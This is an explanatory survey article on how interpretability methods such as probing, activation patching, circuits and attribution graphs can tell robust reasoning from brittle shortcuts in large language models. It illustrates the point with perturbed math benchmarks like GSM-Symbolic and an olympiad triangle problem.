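# Telling robust reasoning mechanisms from brittle strategies in large language models by interpretability

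## What robust and brittle mean, and why accuracy cannot tell them apart

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Such models now answer hard questions in mathematics, logic and programming, but a correct answer alone does not show how the network produced it. The network may have used a procedure that would still work if the names and numbers in the problem were changed. Or it may have relied on a detail specific to that version of the problem, in which case a small change can make it fail. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, offers a way to find out which happened.

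Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, propose a research competition on telling robust reasoning from brittle strategies, using questions from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO). They consider a laboratory or education provider that must choose between several models with similar test scores but quite different reliability.

### How a transformer produces an answer

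Almost all of these models are transformers, networks that process text as small pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a group of digits. For each token, the network looks up a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back into it. Researchers call this updated vector the residual stream, and every token position has its own.

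A layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions by computing a weight for each earlier position and adding a weighted mix of information from those positions to the residual stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. It passes the vector at that position through many units called neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector, and adds their combined output back to the residual stream. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the output distribution. A program picks one token from it, appends the token to the text and runs the network again.

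Given the prompt "36 + 47 =", attention heads at the equals sign might bring in information about 36 and 47, MLPs might combine the two, and the output distribution might then put most of its probability on "83". The architecture doesn't require the parts to divide the work this way. Training determines what each part does but leaves no record of it, so researchers have to work it out afterwards by looking for the parts that matter (a circuit) and swapping values inside them (patching).

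A forward pass, one run through all the model's layers, has a fixed depth. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a task needing more sequential steps as the input grows therefore will not, in general, fit into one pass. A model can get round this by writing out intermediate results before its answer, which researchers call chain of thought. Each written token becomes input to the next pass, so the number of steps can grow with the difficulty of the problem. The paper cites a theoretical result that, in an idealised setting, a transformer allowed *t* written steps can simulate *t* steps of any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Without written steps, a mechanism for such a task has to fit into one pass, so it can be general only up to some problem size.

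### Memorised answers, heuristics and general procedures

A mechanism is the computation that identifiable parts of the network perform to turn an input into an answer. Mechanisms differ in how much of a task they cover. The narrowest is memorisation, in which the network reproduces the answer that followed the same question, or a nearly identical one, in its training data. A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer, or part of it, only for a limited class of inputs. A general procedure gives the right answer for every input of the task, at least up to some size, even if nothing similar appeared in training.

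*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a heuristic that language models use for addition. A model writes a sum from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so it has to write the first digit before it has written the rest of the sum. The paper's evidence suggests that models guess the carry by looking one digit ahead. This is enough for 163 + 255, where the tens digits add to 11 and raise the leading digit from 3 to 4. It isn't enough for 147 + 255, where the tens digits add to 9 and the carry into the hundreds depends on the units.

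General procedures need memory too, so relying on memory does not by itself make a strategy brittle. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, point out that anyone who adds 42 and 57 digit by digit must already know that 2 + 7 and 4 + 5 are both 9. They call such items unit rules. They define a model as reasoning by rules if it needs a finite number of unit rules that a training set of reasonable size can easily cover, and as reasoning by cases otherwise. Column addition can handle numbers of any length with a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for the carry, whereas memorizing whole sums takes a new entry for every pair of numbers.

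### Robustness is a relation

In everyday speech "robust" describes a single thing, such as a coffee machine. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that the word is hard to put to use until someone has said what must stay stable and under which changes. Their definition has four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable, the modifier is the thing that changes, the domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how much movement in the target one will accept. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M, in domain D and with tolerance α, if for every m in D

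d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

where do(M = m) means that somebody sets M to m, and d measures how far T moves as a result.

For a language model solving a problem, the target is the correctness of the answer, the modifier is the problem, and the domain is a stated family of variants, such as all rewordings or all changes to the numbers that leave the problem solvable. A mechanism is robust if it keeps giving correct answers across that family. A brittle strategy works on the original problem but fails on variants that a correct procedure would handle. The same mechanism can be robust to new names and brittle to longer numbers. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) requires resilience to both surface changes and deeper logical distractions, and a model could easily handle one and not the other.

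The tolerance matters as much as the domain. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on the robustness requirements of the European Union's AI Act, would set a tighter tolerance where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions. Štefánik and colleagues label a model non-robust on a problem only if it gets a majority of the variants wrong, so a model that fails four rewordings in ten still counts as robust, although the organisers plan to leave out cases that are not clear-cut. Someone who needs the right answer every time would want a stricter rule.

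### Three ways to add

Suppose one program adds two two-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a table of all 8,100 sums. A second adds the digits from right to left and carries. A third follows the same rules as the second, but its input stage discards everything before a comma.

| Solver | 36 + 47 | 347 + 285 | 1,204 + 398 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 83 | no entry | no entry |
| Carry procedure | 83 | 632 | 1602 |
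| Carry procedure that misreads commas | 83 | 632 | 602 |

On two-digit sums, all three score 100%. The table has no entries for three-digit sums, and extending it would take another 810,000 for pairs of three-digit numbers alone. A patch that needs fewer entries is to split long numbers into two-digit blocks and add each pair of blocks from memory. *Learning to Execute* (2014), an early study of neural networks that predict the output of programs, mentions this trick. Without carrying between blocks, it gets about half of random four-digit sums right, a score that could be mistaken for a partial grasp of addition.

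The comma solver fails for a different reason. It adds correctly, and gives the right total if someone types 1204 without the comma. Anyone who saw only the wrong answer 602 might conclude that it cannot add. Real models can also fail because of how their input is split, though in their case commas helped. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, older OpenAI models, split long numbers into tokens of up to three digits, starting from the left, so that 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found that adding commas, which makes the groups line up from the right, substantially improved the models' arithmetic. The errors without commas followed regular patterns, which suggests a systematic computation working on badly split input. A model can also make mistakes in carrying out a sound rule. When Hu and colleagues trained models to recite and follow explicit rules for addition, the models always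 selected the right rule, but in rare cases deleted two digits from a list when the rule called for deleting one.

The same group also looked for something like the lookup table in trained networks. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. With a random 70% of the pairs for training, it got 100% of the rest right. Then they withheld a square of 441 pairs, those in which both numbers are from 40 to 60, and trained again on everything else. The new model had more training data, yet its accuracy collapsed in the middle of the square and held up only near the edges, where similar sums had been in training. Writing out the steps digit by digit changed which of the withheld sums the model got wrong, but it still failed on some. It could do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which needs 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, a step that no training example contained.

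This is good evidence that GPT-2, trained in this way, relies on neighbouring cases. It is weaker evidence about any particular model that scores 100%, because the network with the hole is a different one, trained on different data. Holes also appeared in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, but both models are now old.

### Why scores leave the dispute open

Researchers in this area disagree about whether the most capable models have begun to reason in a general way or are still very good pattern matchers that often succeed by using spurious cues. Štefánik and colleagues call this disagreement foundational. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) takes the sceptical side. It argues that a model that places Paris in Europe has adjusted its stored vectors until the distances between Paris, France and Europe agree, but has no rule that containment carries over from city to country to continent. It likewise treats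 a correct syllogism as a probable sequence of words. The argument is strongest for invented names, for which a model has no stored facts, and the paper cites sharp drops in performance on them.

By contrast, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models add using a compact algorithm that nobody taught them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds a significant gap between correct answers and faithful reasoning, though the gap is smaller in the best and largest models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) falls in between, reporting that models do arithmetic by combining many memorised rules.

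The distinction between reasoning and pattern matching may also be too crude. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 46 language models with two groups of people on everyday common-sense problems and found similar patterns of response. Inside the models they found both abstract representations and ones tied to the content of the problem, and the content-bound ones were what made the models' answers resemble people's. If everyday human reasoning works in much the same way, as they suggest, then showing that a model matches patterns does not show that it falls short of human reasoning, and one still has to find out how wide a range of problems its patterns cover.

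Test accuracy can't distinguish a robust mechanism from a brittle one if both give the same answers on the test, however much they differ on other inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. On the standard test, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first. Accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with chance at 50%. A model that answers "follows" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first would score zero on these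 pairs and still do well on the standard test.

Overlap with training data also makes scores harder to interpret. Nwadike and colleagues compare two hypothetical models, one trained on three school mathematics problems of some type and the other on ten thousand. The first may have to work out the next problem while the second only applies a familiar pattern, but both get the same score for a correct answer.

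Testing a model on variants of a problem does expose failures. Štefánik and colleagues report that rewording alone took GPT-5.2 from 100% correct to 60% on one olympiad problem, though they chose their examples to show that such drops occur, so the figure is not an average. But a set of variants is also finite, and passing it shows only that the model handles those variants. If researchers knew the mechanism, they could work out where it should fail before testing those cases, just as seeing the lookup table is enough to predict errors on three-digit numbers.

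Some evidence suggests that a network's internals hold this information. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) calls models that do poorly on such diagnostic sentences "heuristic" and those that do well "generalizing". *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that the weights of the 100 BERTs essentially split the same way, with each group in its own low-error region. That is encouraging, but the researchers already had a test that revealed the difference.

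In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the general case for examining models' internals. They want claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour, and they judge that none of four common families of method yet meets all three standards. Nwadike and colleagues prefer to examine a model's written steps rather than its internals, because an observer can read and check the steps. This helps only to the extent that the written steps reflect the computation behind the answer.

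### Three separate questions

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating three questions as one: whether the model's answers stay correct across variants, whether it uses the same mechanism on each variant, and whether that mechanism is general. The adding programs show that a "yes" to one question does not guarantee a "yes" to the others. A program that uses the table for two-digit sums and carries for longer ones stays correct across variants but uses two mechanisms. The comma solver uses one general mechanism throughout, but its answers do not stay correct. The plain table gives the correct total for both 36 + 47 and 47 + 36 by the same mechanism, but that mechanism is not general, since it cannot add 100 and 1.

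Each question also needs different evidence. Researchers can determine stability by testing the model on variants with known answers, but only for the family of variants they test. To find out whether the mechanism is the same, they have to compare the model's internal computation across variants. Generality is the hardest to establish because it concerns inputs that nobody has tried. It requires an account of what the mechanism computes that is precise enough for a test to show it is wrong.

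## Building variants that expose brittle strategies

To find out whether a model's answers stay correct when a problem changes, researchers need many versions of the problem and the right answer to each. Writing these by hand is slow, and an error in the answer key looks like an error by the model. Most groups therefore turn the problem into a template that a computer fills with new values, and attach a program that calculates the answer from those values.

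### From a problem to a template

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print a typical example. A cook can peel N1 shrimps a minute and sauté N2 shrimps in T minutes, and the question is how long she needs to peel and sauté TOTAL shrimps. The variables are her name, the food and the four numbers, each with a list of allowed values (N1 runs from 4 to 15, for instance). The constraints require both N1 and N2 to divide TOTAL, so that the steps come out in whole numbers. The program computes

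TOTAL / N1 + (TOTAL / N2) × T

The answer for 90 shrimps, at 6 a minute and in batches of 30 that take 10 minutes each, is 90/6 + 3 × 10 = 45 minutes. The answer for 200 clams, at 10 a minute and in batches of 40 that take 15 minutes each, is 200/10 + 5 × 15 = 95 minutes. Both problems take the same steps, so a solver with a general procedure should solve both.

The template also defines the scope of a robustness claim, which covers every variant the template can generate. There are usually many variants, so researchers test a sample. In this example, the numbers alone allow 2,096 valid combinations, before any change of name or food.

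### GSM-Symbolic and the irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) brought this method wide attention with *GSM-Symbolic*. They made templates from 100 test questions in GSM8K, a public set of school word problems that need only the four arithmetic operations. They then generated 50 versions of each question and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. To catch faulty templates, they checked that each one reproduced the original answer from the original values, read ten random samples per template, and reviewed any question that fewer than two models got right.

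Most models did worse on the variants. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, fell from 87.0% on the 100 originals to 79.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did. The researchers hypothesized that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

They also made some problems longer, for example by adding price bands to a question about the cost of a phone call. With two extra clauses, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell to 41.8%, whereas o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 94.0%, slightly above its 92.7% on the ordinary variants. But a longer problem needs more steps, so a fall in accuracy here is weak evidence of a brittle strategy.

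The best-known part of the paper adds a clause to each question that should not change the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On a set of such questions, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for the much smaller Phi-3-mini. When the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question, all without the extra clause, some models improved and others did not.

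### Searching for the variants that fail

Mondorf and colleagues argue that random sampling makes models look more robust than they are, because it can miss a few hard combinations among thousands of easy ones. Their method, logic-preserving difficulty scaling, searches for the hard ones using a score of how much a variant disrupts a given model's reasoning. To compute the score, they average the model's internal vectors over its written response, at a layer about two-thirds of the way up, and measure how far this average lies from those of 200 correct responses to other versions of the same template. They use Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where correct responses hardly vary. For Llama-3.1-8B, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one 74% to 80% of the time, depending on the dataset.

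The search starts from one version and changes one slot at a time, with a few random versions mixed in. It discards most candidates before the model answers them, using a score that depends only on the question and takes little compute. It then keeps the 16 highest-scoring versions and repeats the process for 15 rounds. On the GSM-Symbolic templates, Llama-3.1-8B's median accuracy on the versions kept at that point fell to 0% after six rounds. Over all the versions the search tried, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 17.6% below its score on the original problems, compared with 9.7% for an equal number of random versions. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama-3.1-70B had the smallest drop under the search, at 2.3%.

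GSM-Symbolic's random samples estimate how often a model fails across a whole template, while these figures show how badly it does in the template's worst regions. A model that scores 0% on the versions a search selects might still get most of the template right. The search also doesn't separate brittleness from plain difficulty. When the researchers read responses, those at medium distance typically contained small arithmetic slips, and only the most distant ones often broke down severely. Some of the failures the search finds may therefore be due to awkward sums.

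### Letting the computer do the arithmetic

Asking a model for only its method is one way to tell a bad method from a calculation error. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, had models answer with a short Python program, which a computer then ran. Their variants form isomorphic families, sets of problems that differ only in their numbers, so one program should solve every problem in a family. They used 1,121 GSM8K problems with 6,701 variants, and 268 problems from MATH, a harder set of competition problems, with 1,513 variants.

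When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reasoned in words, it got 97.0% of the original GSM8K problems right and 73.8% of the variants. When it wrote programs, it got 96.8% and 77.0%. Programs reduced the drop only from 23.2 points to 19.8, which suggests that bad arithmetic didn't cause most of it. The programs repeatedly failed to round. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest number of boxes that will hold 48 books, at 12 to a box. A program that divides the number of books by 12 gets this right, but for 50 books it returns 4.17 when the answer is 5. Rounding such outputs automatically raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the variants from 69.2% to 76.0%.

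They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on correct programs. Its results became more uniform within each family, but the gap between originals and variants barely narrowed, from 14.4 to 13.7 points. The model had become more likely to fail on a whole family at once, so a consistent procedure is not necessarily a correct one.

The size of the gaps is less certain. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the answer key is wrong for about 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants. They report that excluding these variants changes the gaps only modestly. But on MATH, a perfect solver would lose about 17 points from errors in the key alone, more than half of the 28 points that GPT-OSS-120B lost. The 2,048-token limit may also have cut off some of the reasoning models' answers, particularly where a variant's numbers made the working longer.

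### A triangle with a coincidence

School problems usually allow the same method whatever the numbers are, but olympiad problems often don't, because their writers choose numbers that fit together in special ways. Štefánik and colleagues have published a template for one such olympiad problem, problem 480182 from the reference set of the second AI Mathematical Olympiad.

In triangle ABC, the bisector of angle B meets side AC at X. A circle passes through A, B and X. Y is the other point on this circle that is as far from C as X is, and line XY meets BC at E. The solver has to write BE as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n. The variables are the three side lengths, and the constraints are CA > BC > 2AB.

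The program relies on the power of a point, which is the square of the point's distance from a circle's centre minus the square of the radius. If a line through a point outside the circle crosses the circle twice, the power equals the product of the distances from the point to the two crossings. With BC = 100, CA = 120 and AB = 40, the steps are as follows.

1. By the angle bisector theorem, CX = BC × CA / (BC + AB) = 12,000/140 = 600/7.
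2. The line from C through X cuts the circle at X and A, so the power of C is CX × CA = 72,000/7.
3. Line BC cuts the circle at B and at one more point, B′. The product of CB and CB′ is again 72,000/7, so CB′ = 720/7, or about 102.9.
4. X and Y lie both on this circle and on the circle around C with radius CX. Every point of line XY, including E, therefore has the same power with respect to both circles. Solving for E gives CE = (BC × CB′ + CX²) / (BC + CB′) = 43,200/497.
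5. BE = 100 − 43,200/497 = 6,500/497. The fraction is in lowest terms, so the answer is 6,997.

Now take BC = 108, CA = 126 and AB = 39, which the template also allows. These sides have a special property: CA² and BC × (BC + AB) are both 15,876. Step 3 then gives CB′ = 108, the same as CB, which means that B and B′ coincide and line BC only touches the circle. In that case the power of E is simply BE², and the calculation shortens to

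BE = (BC² − CX²) / (2 × BC)

A solver might assume that line BC always touches the circle, find CX from the bisector theorem as before, and use this formula.

| Sides BC, CA, AB | BE by the full procedure | Answer | BE by the shortcut | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108, 126, 39 | 702/49 | 751 | 702/49 | 751 |
| 100, 120, 40 | 6,500/497 | 6,997 | 650/49 | 699 |

On the second triangle, the two lengths are about 13.08 and 13.27, too close for a rough drawing to reveal the mistake. The shortcut is an invented example, and the challenge paper does not attribute it to any model.

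Changing the numbers exposes this shortcut only if line BC no longer happens to touch the circle. Doubling every side to 216, 252 and 78 keeps BC touching it, so the shortcut gives the correct answer, 1,453. A solver that fails on nearly all other triangles would pass a test made up of triangles like this one.

The example also shows why a failure can be hard to interpret. A solver that checks that line BC touches the circle before using the short formula has made no mistake. With sides 100, 120 and 40, it needs the longer route, so the variant is harder for it. Zhou and colleagues give this as a reason their results may not carry over to competition mathematics, where new numbers often change which strategies are valid.

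Templates can also be brittle. The published program finds the fraction by trying denominators up to 999. That is enough for both triangles in the table, but changing CA in the second triangle from 120 to 121 makes the exact length 826,500/66,829. The program would return a nearby fraction with a smaller denominator, and a model that solved the problem correctly would get no credit.

### Seven ways to change an olympiad problem

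In the challenge set by Štefánik and colleagues, entrants must predict from a model's internals which correct answers will fail when the question is changed. They have implemented seven types of change so far, and for each they give at least one example of a drop in accuracy. The changes they list do not include new numbers.

| Type | What changes | Accuracy on the original and after the change |
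|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | The wording, with the meaning kept | GPT-5.2: 100% to 60% |
| Rename | Names of variables or entities | Qwen3.5: 60% to 20% |
| Domain | The setting, with the mathematics kept | Qwen3.5: 60% to 10% |
| Distract | Irrelevant but plausible information comes in | Qwen3.5: 60% to 20% |
| Typos | Harmless typing or formatting errors come in | Gemini-3.1 Pro: 60% to 30%; Qwen3.5: 60% to 30% |
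| Expert perturbation | An edit that keeps the answer but plays on conventions or unstated assumptions | GPT-OSS-120B: 70% to 20% |
| Expert no-solution | The problem no longer has an answer, for example because a premise is missing | Qwen3.5: 100% to 10%; Qwen3-8B: 100% to 10% |

All of these, like GPT-5.2's drop, are hand-picked single cases, so the table doesn't show how common such failures are or which model is most robust. Four of the five Qwen3.5 entries concern the same problem.

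GPT-5.2's drop happened on the triangle problem. Rewording the problem doesn't change the triangle's sides, so a shortcut that depends on them would have worked equally well before and after, and cannot by itself explain the drop. Unless the drop was partly luck, the new wording must have changed how the model read the problem or which method it chose.

### Other reasons why accuracy drops

With so few attempts, these drops may well be due to chance. A model usually picks its tokens at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. All the figures in the table are multiples of 10%, which is consistent with ten attempts per version. If so, Gemini-3.1 Pro's drop is from six right answers to three, and two equally hard versions would differ by at least that much over a third of the time. GPT-5.2's drop from ten to six is better evidence, though chance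 would still produce such a gap about 9% of the time. Selecting the largest drops from many comparisons makes flukes even more likely. Detecting a true fall from 60% to 30% reasonably reliably takes around forty runs of each version.

Chance also affects scores when a model always picks its most probable token, because the names and numbers in each variant are drawn at random. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided their 5,000 questions into 50 sets of 100 and found it revealing that Phi-3.5-mini's score varied by about 15 points between sets. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistical critique in ICLR Blogposts, argues that such a spread is to be expected. If a model gets each question right with probability p, its score on N questions has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.82 and N = 100 that is 3.8 points, and the observed standard deviation was 3.4. The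 score on the originals is also uncertain because there are only 100 of them. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 right, which is compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 93%, a range that includes its 82.1% average on the variants.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 of the 25 models. Their analysis gives each template its own level of difficulty, because fifty versions of one question are not independent pieces of evidence. Under this analysis, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may also have changed, because a hundred originals are too few to detect a small drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops significant with their own test, but acknowledge that these drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

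Even a real drop may only mean that the variants are harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues illustrate their method with a template based on a question about 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. The same statistical critique estimates that these larger numbers would cut Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all the sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%, even with perfect reasoning. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the benchmark, although the estimate covers just one template. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers are larger across the whole dataset, and that the change was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight affected models after allowing for number size. One small model, Phi-2, no longer showed a significant drop when it wrote Python code to do the sums.

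This objection does not explain every drop. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B handled larger numbers fairly well, and did significantly worse on the variants only when the prompt used the original GSM8K style of worked solution. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for these drops except patterns learned in training. The two models are probably the best candidates for a brittle strategy in the GSM-Symbolic data, though they are small and date from 2024.

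A changed question can also be unclear. A program can recompute an answer when the numbers change, but somebody has to judge whether a rewording or an extra clause leaves the answer unchanged. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, repeats the irrelevant-clause test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were not public, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. With all 945, the results closely matched the original ones. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 it judged truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that a bag "used to contain 8 kgs" last season, since a reader might take this as a correction. On those 117, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

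This is good evidence that ambiguity explains much of the effect in the newer models, but it isn't conclusive. The judge was a language model and may have rejected the clauses that mislead language models. A second judge, Opus, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Some of the original mistakes are also hard to attribute to ambiguity. Mirzadeh and colleagues asked o1-preview what a shopper should pay now, given today's prices and the remark that prices were 10% lower last year. The model took 10% off and answered $261.90, when the correct answer was $291.

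Variants without a solution test whether a model checks that the premises are sufficient, which is a separate skill from solving the problem. A model may have a sound procedure for every solvable version and still skip this check. Skipping it is a serious fault in practice, so Qwen3.5's fall from 100% to 10% matters. But the fall is weak evidence about whether the procedure behind the original answer was general, so it makes sense to report such variants separately.

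Finally, a model's training data may contain the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest it as one reason for the drops they found, since a model that has seen a GSM8K question may remember the answer. Memorisation is itself a brittle strategy, so such a drop is genuine, but it may reflect an inflated score on the original questions more than trouble with new ones. Contamination can also hide brittleness. The GSM-Symbolic templates and questions have been public since 2024, and a newer model may do well on them because it trained on them. For their challenge, Štefánik and colleagues promise that half the problems will never have appeared online, and they keep the 30 test problems on their own servers.

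## Finding the internal parts that produce an answer

We can't tell from GPT-5.2's answers alone whether it misread the reworded triangle problem or chose a worse method. To settle such questions, researchers have to examine the model's computation. Some methods only read values inside the network. Others change a value and check whether the answer changes, which supports a stronger claim about what produces the answer. The most demanding methods start from a complete algorithm and test whether the network carries it out.

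### Reading the vectors

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. They might run the model on several thousand sums, record the residual stream at the equals sign in one layer, and label each vector by whether the units digits produce a carry. Training then adjusts the weights W and the constant c in

φ(x) = σ(Wx + c)

where x is the vector and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The aim is for φ(x) to be near 1 for sums with a carry and near 0 for the rest. What comes out is the probe's accuracy on sums it hasn't seen.

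High probe accuracy shows that the vector contains enough information to recover the property, but not that the model uses it. If the vector stores only the two units digits, a probe can add them and compare the total with 9.5, detecting a carry that the model never computed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and revealed many kinds of information in models' activations, but that researchers still need to be careful about what the presence of this information proves. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that unless we know what a feature does, a probe cannot distinguish features that cause the answer from those that merely accompany it.

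The logit lens needs no training. After its last layer, a transformer multiplies the vector by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The lens applies the same matrix to the vector from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W_out · norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream after the chosen layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling before the output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This ranks the tokens at each layer. For "36 + 47 =", the token "83" might reach the top at layer 20 of 32, which would suggest the answer is already available by then.

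Unlike a probe, the lens can't learn to compute a property itself, because it uses the model's own output matrix. But it detects only information that this matrix can already map to output tokens, so it would miss a carry stored in a direction the matrix ignores. Barez and colleagues also cover the tuned lens, a variant that learns a separate transformation for each layer. Neither version changes anything inside the network, so neither can show that later layers use the information it displays.

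### Removing and replacing parts

Researchers can test whether a model needs a component by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero, random noise or its average value, and then measuring how much worse the model does. If accuracy on sums falls from 95% to 20% without a certain attention head, the model needs something from that head, but researchers can't tell what from this result alone. The head may move a digit to where the model adds it, or it may only keep the vectors at their usual scale. If the head never normally outputs zero, setting its output to zero also gives later layers an input unlike anything from training, and they may fail for that reason alone.

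Activation patching avoids this last problem by taking the new value from another real run. It requires two inputs, a base x and a counterfactual x′, that differ in a controlled way, so structured variants are useful here too. Researchers run the model on x′ and store the value of a component R. Then they run it on x, overwrite R with the stored value, and compute

effect of R = m(M with R set to R(x′), run on x) − m(M run on x)

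where M is the model and m is some measure of its output. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use the logit difference, the score of the right answer to x′ minus the score of the right answer to x.

If the base is "36 + 47 =" and the counterfactual is "36 + 41 =", m is the score of 77 minus the score of 83. If m is −6 on the normal run and 1 after the patch (invented values), the effect is 7, and the model now slightly prefers 77. The component therefore carries information that differs between the two inputs and that the answer depends on. This could be the number 41, its last digit, the units digit of the total, or the whole total, and we can't tell which from this one pair.

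The choice of counterfactual determines which components patching can identify. One much-studied test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". Mueller and colleagues note that if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right person over a random name. The components that do this may differ from those that work out which of the two people receives the apple.

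### Circuits

Patching one component at a time identifies important components but not the connections between them. Circuit discovery treats the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and the edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another. The method scores each edge by the effect of replacing the activations passed along it, then keeps the highest-scoring edges.

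Exact scores require a separate run for every edge, which takes too long in a large model. Attribution patching estimates them all at once with a gradient, the rate at which m changes as a value changes:

estimated effect = (value on x′ − value on x) · gradient of m

This would be exact if the network were linear, but it isn't. A more accurate version averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs. Mask-based methods instead learn a number for each edge, training these numbers to preserve the model's behavior with as few edges as possible.

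To check the result, researchers replace everything outside the circuit and compute its faithfulness,

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" is the model with every component replaced. Suppose the right answer leads by 6 in the full model, trails by 6 when everything is replaced, and leads by 3 with only the circuit intact. Then f = (3 + 6)/(6 + 6) = 0.75.

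A faithful circuit shows which parts of a model carry out a computation, but not how they do it. Of two circuits made of the same heads, one could do column addition and the other a table lookup. Scoring edges one at a time can also mislead, because if two edges carry the same information, replacing either one alone may change nothing, and both get a low score.

### Features and attribution graphs

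To say what a circuit's parts represent, researchers would like to read single neurons, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector h in terms of a much larger dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)
ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training uses vectors from a large body of text and needs no labels. It usually minimises |h − ĥ|² plus a penalty on the total activity in f. Each vector yields a short list of active features, and people label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. These labels are guesses, and ĥ never matches h exactly. The list also describes only what a vector contains, not what the network does with it.

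Transcoders get closer to the computation because they learn to produce an MLP's output from its input, so their features can stand in for its neurons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a transcoder with 30 million features to replace the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. For a given prompt, they run this replacement model with the original's attention patterns held fixed, and add error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They then build an attribution graph by computing how strongly each active feature influences the other features and the output, and removing the weak links.

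In the graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, and the Texas and "capital" features lead to the answer, Austin. The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

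The swap is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step on this prompt. However, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. Each graph also covers a single prompt. Since the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended where it did. This limits research on brittleness, because an irrelevant clause may cause errors by drawing attention away from the relevant numbers.

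### Testing an algorithm: the price-tag task

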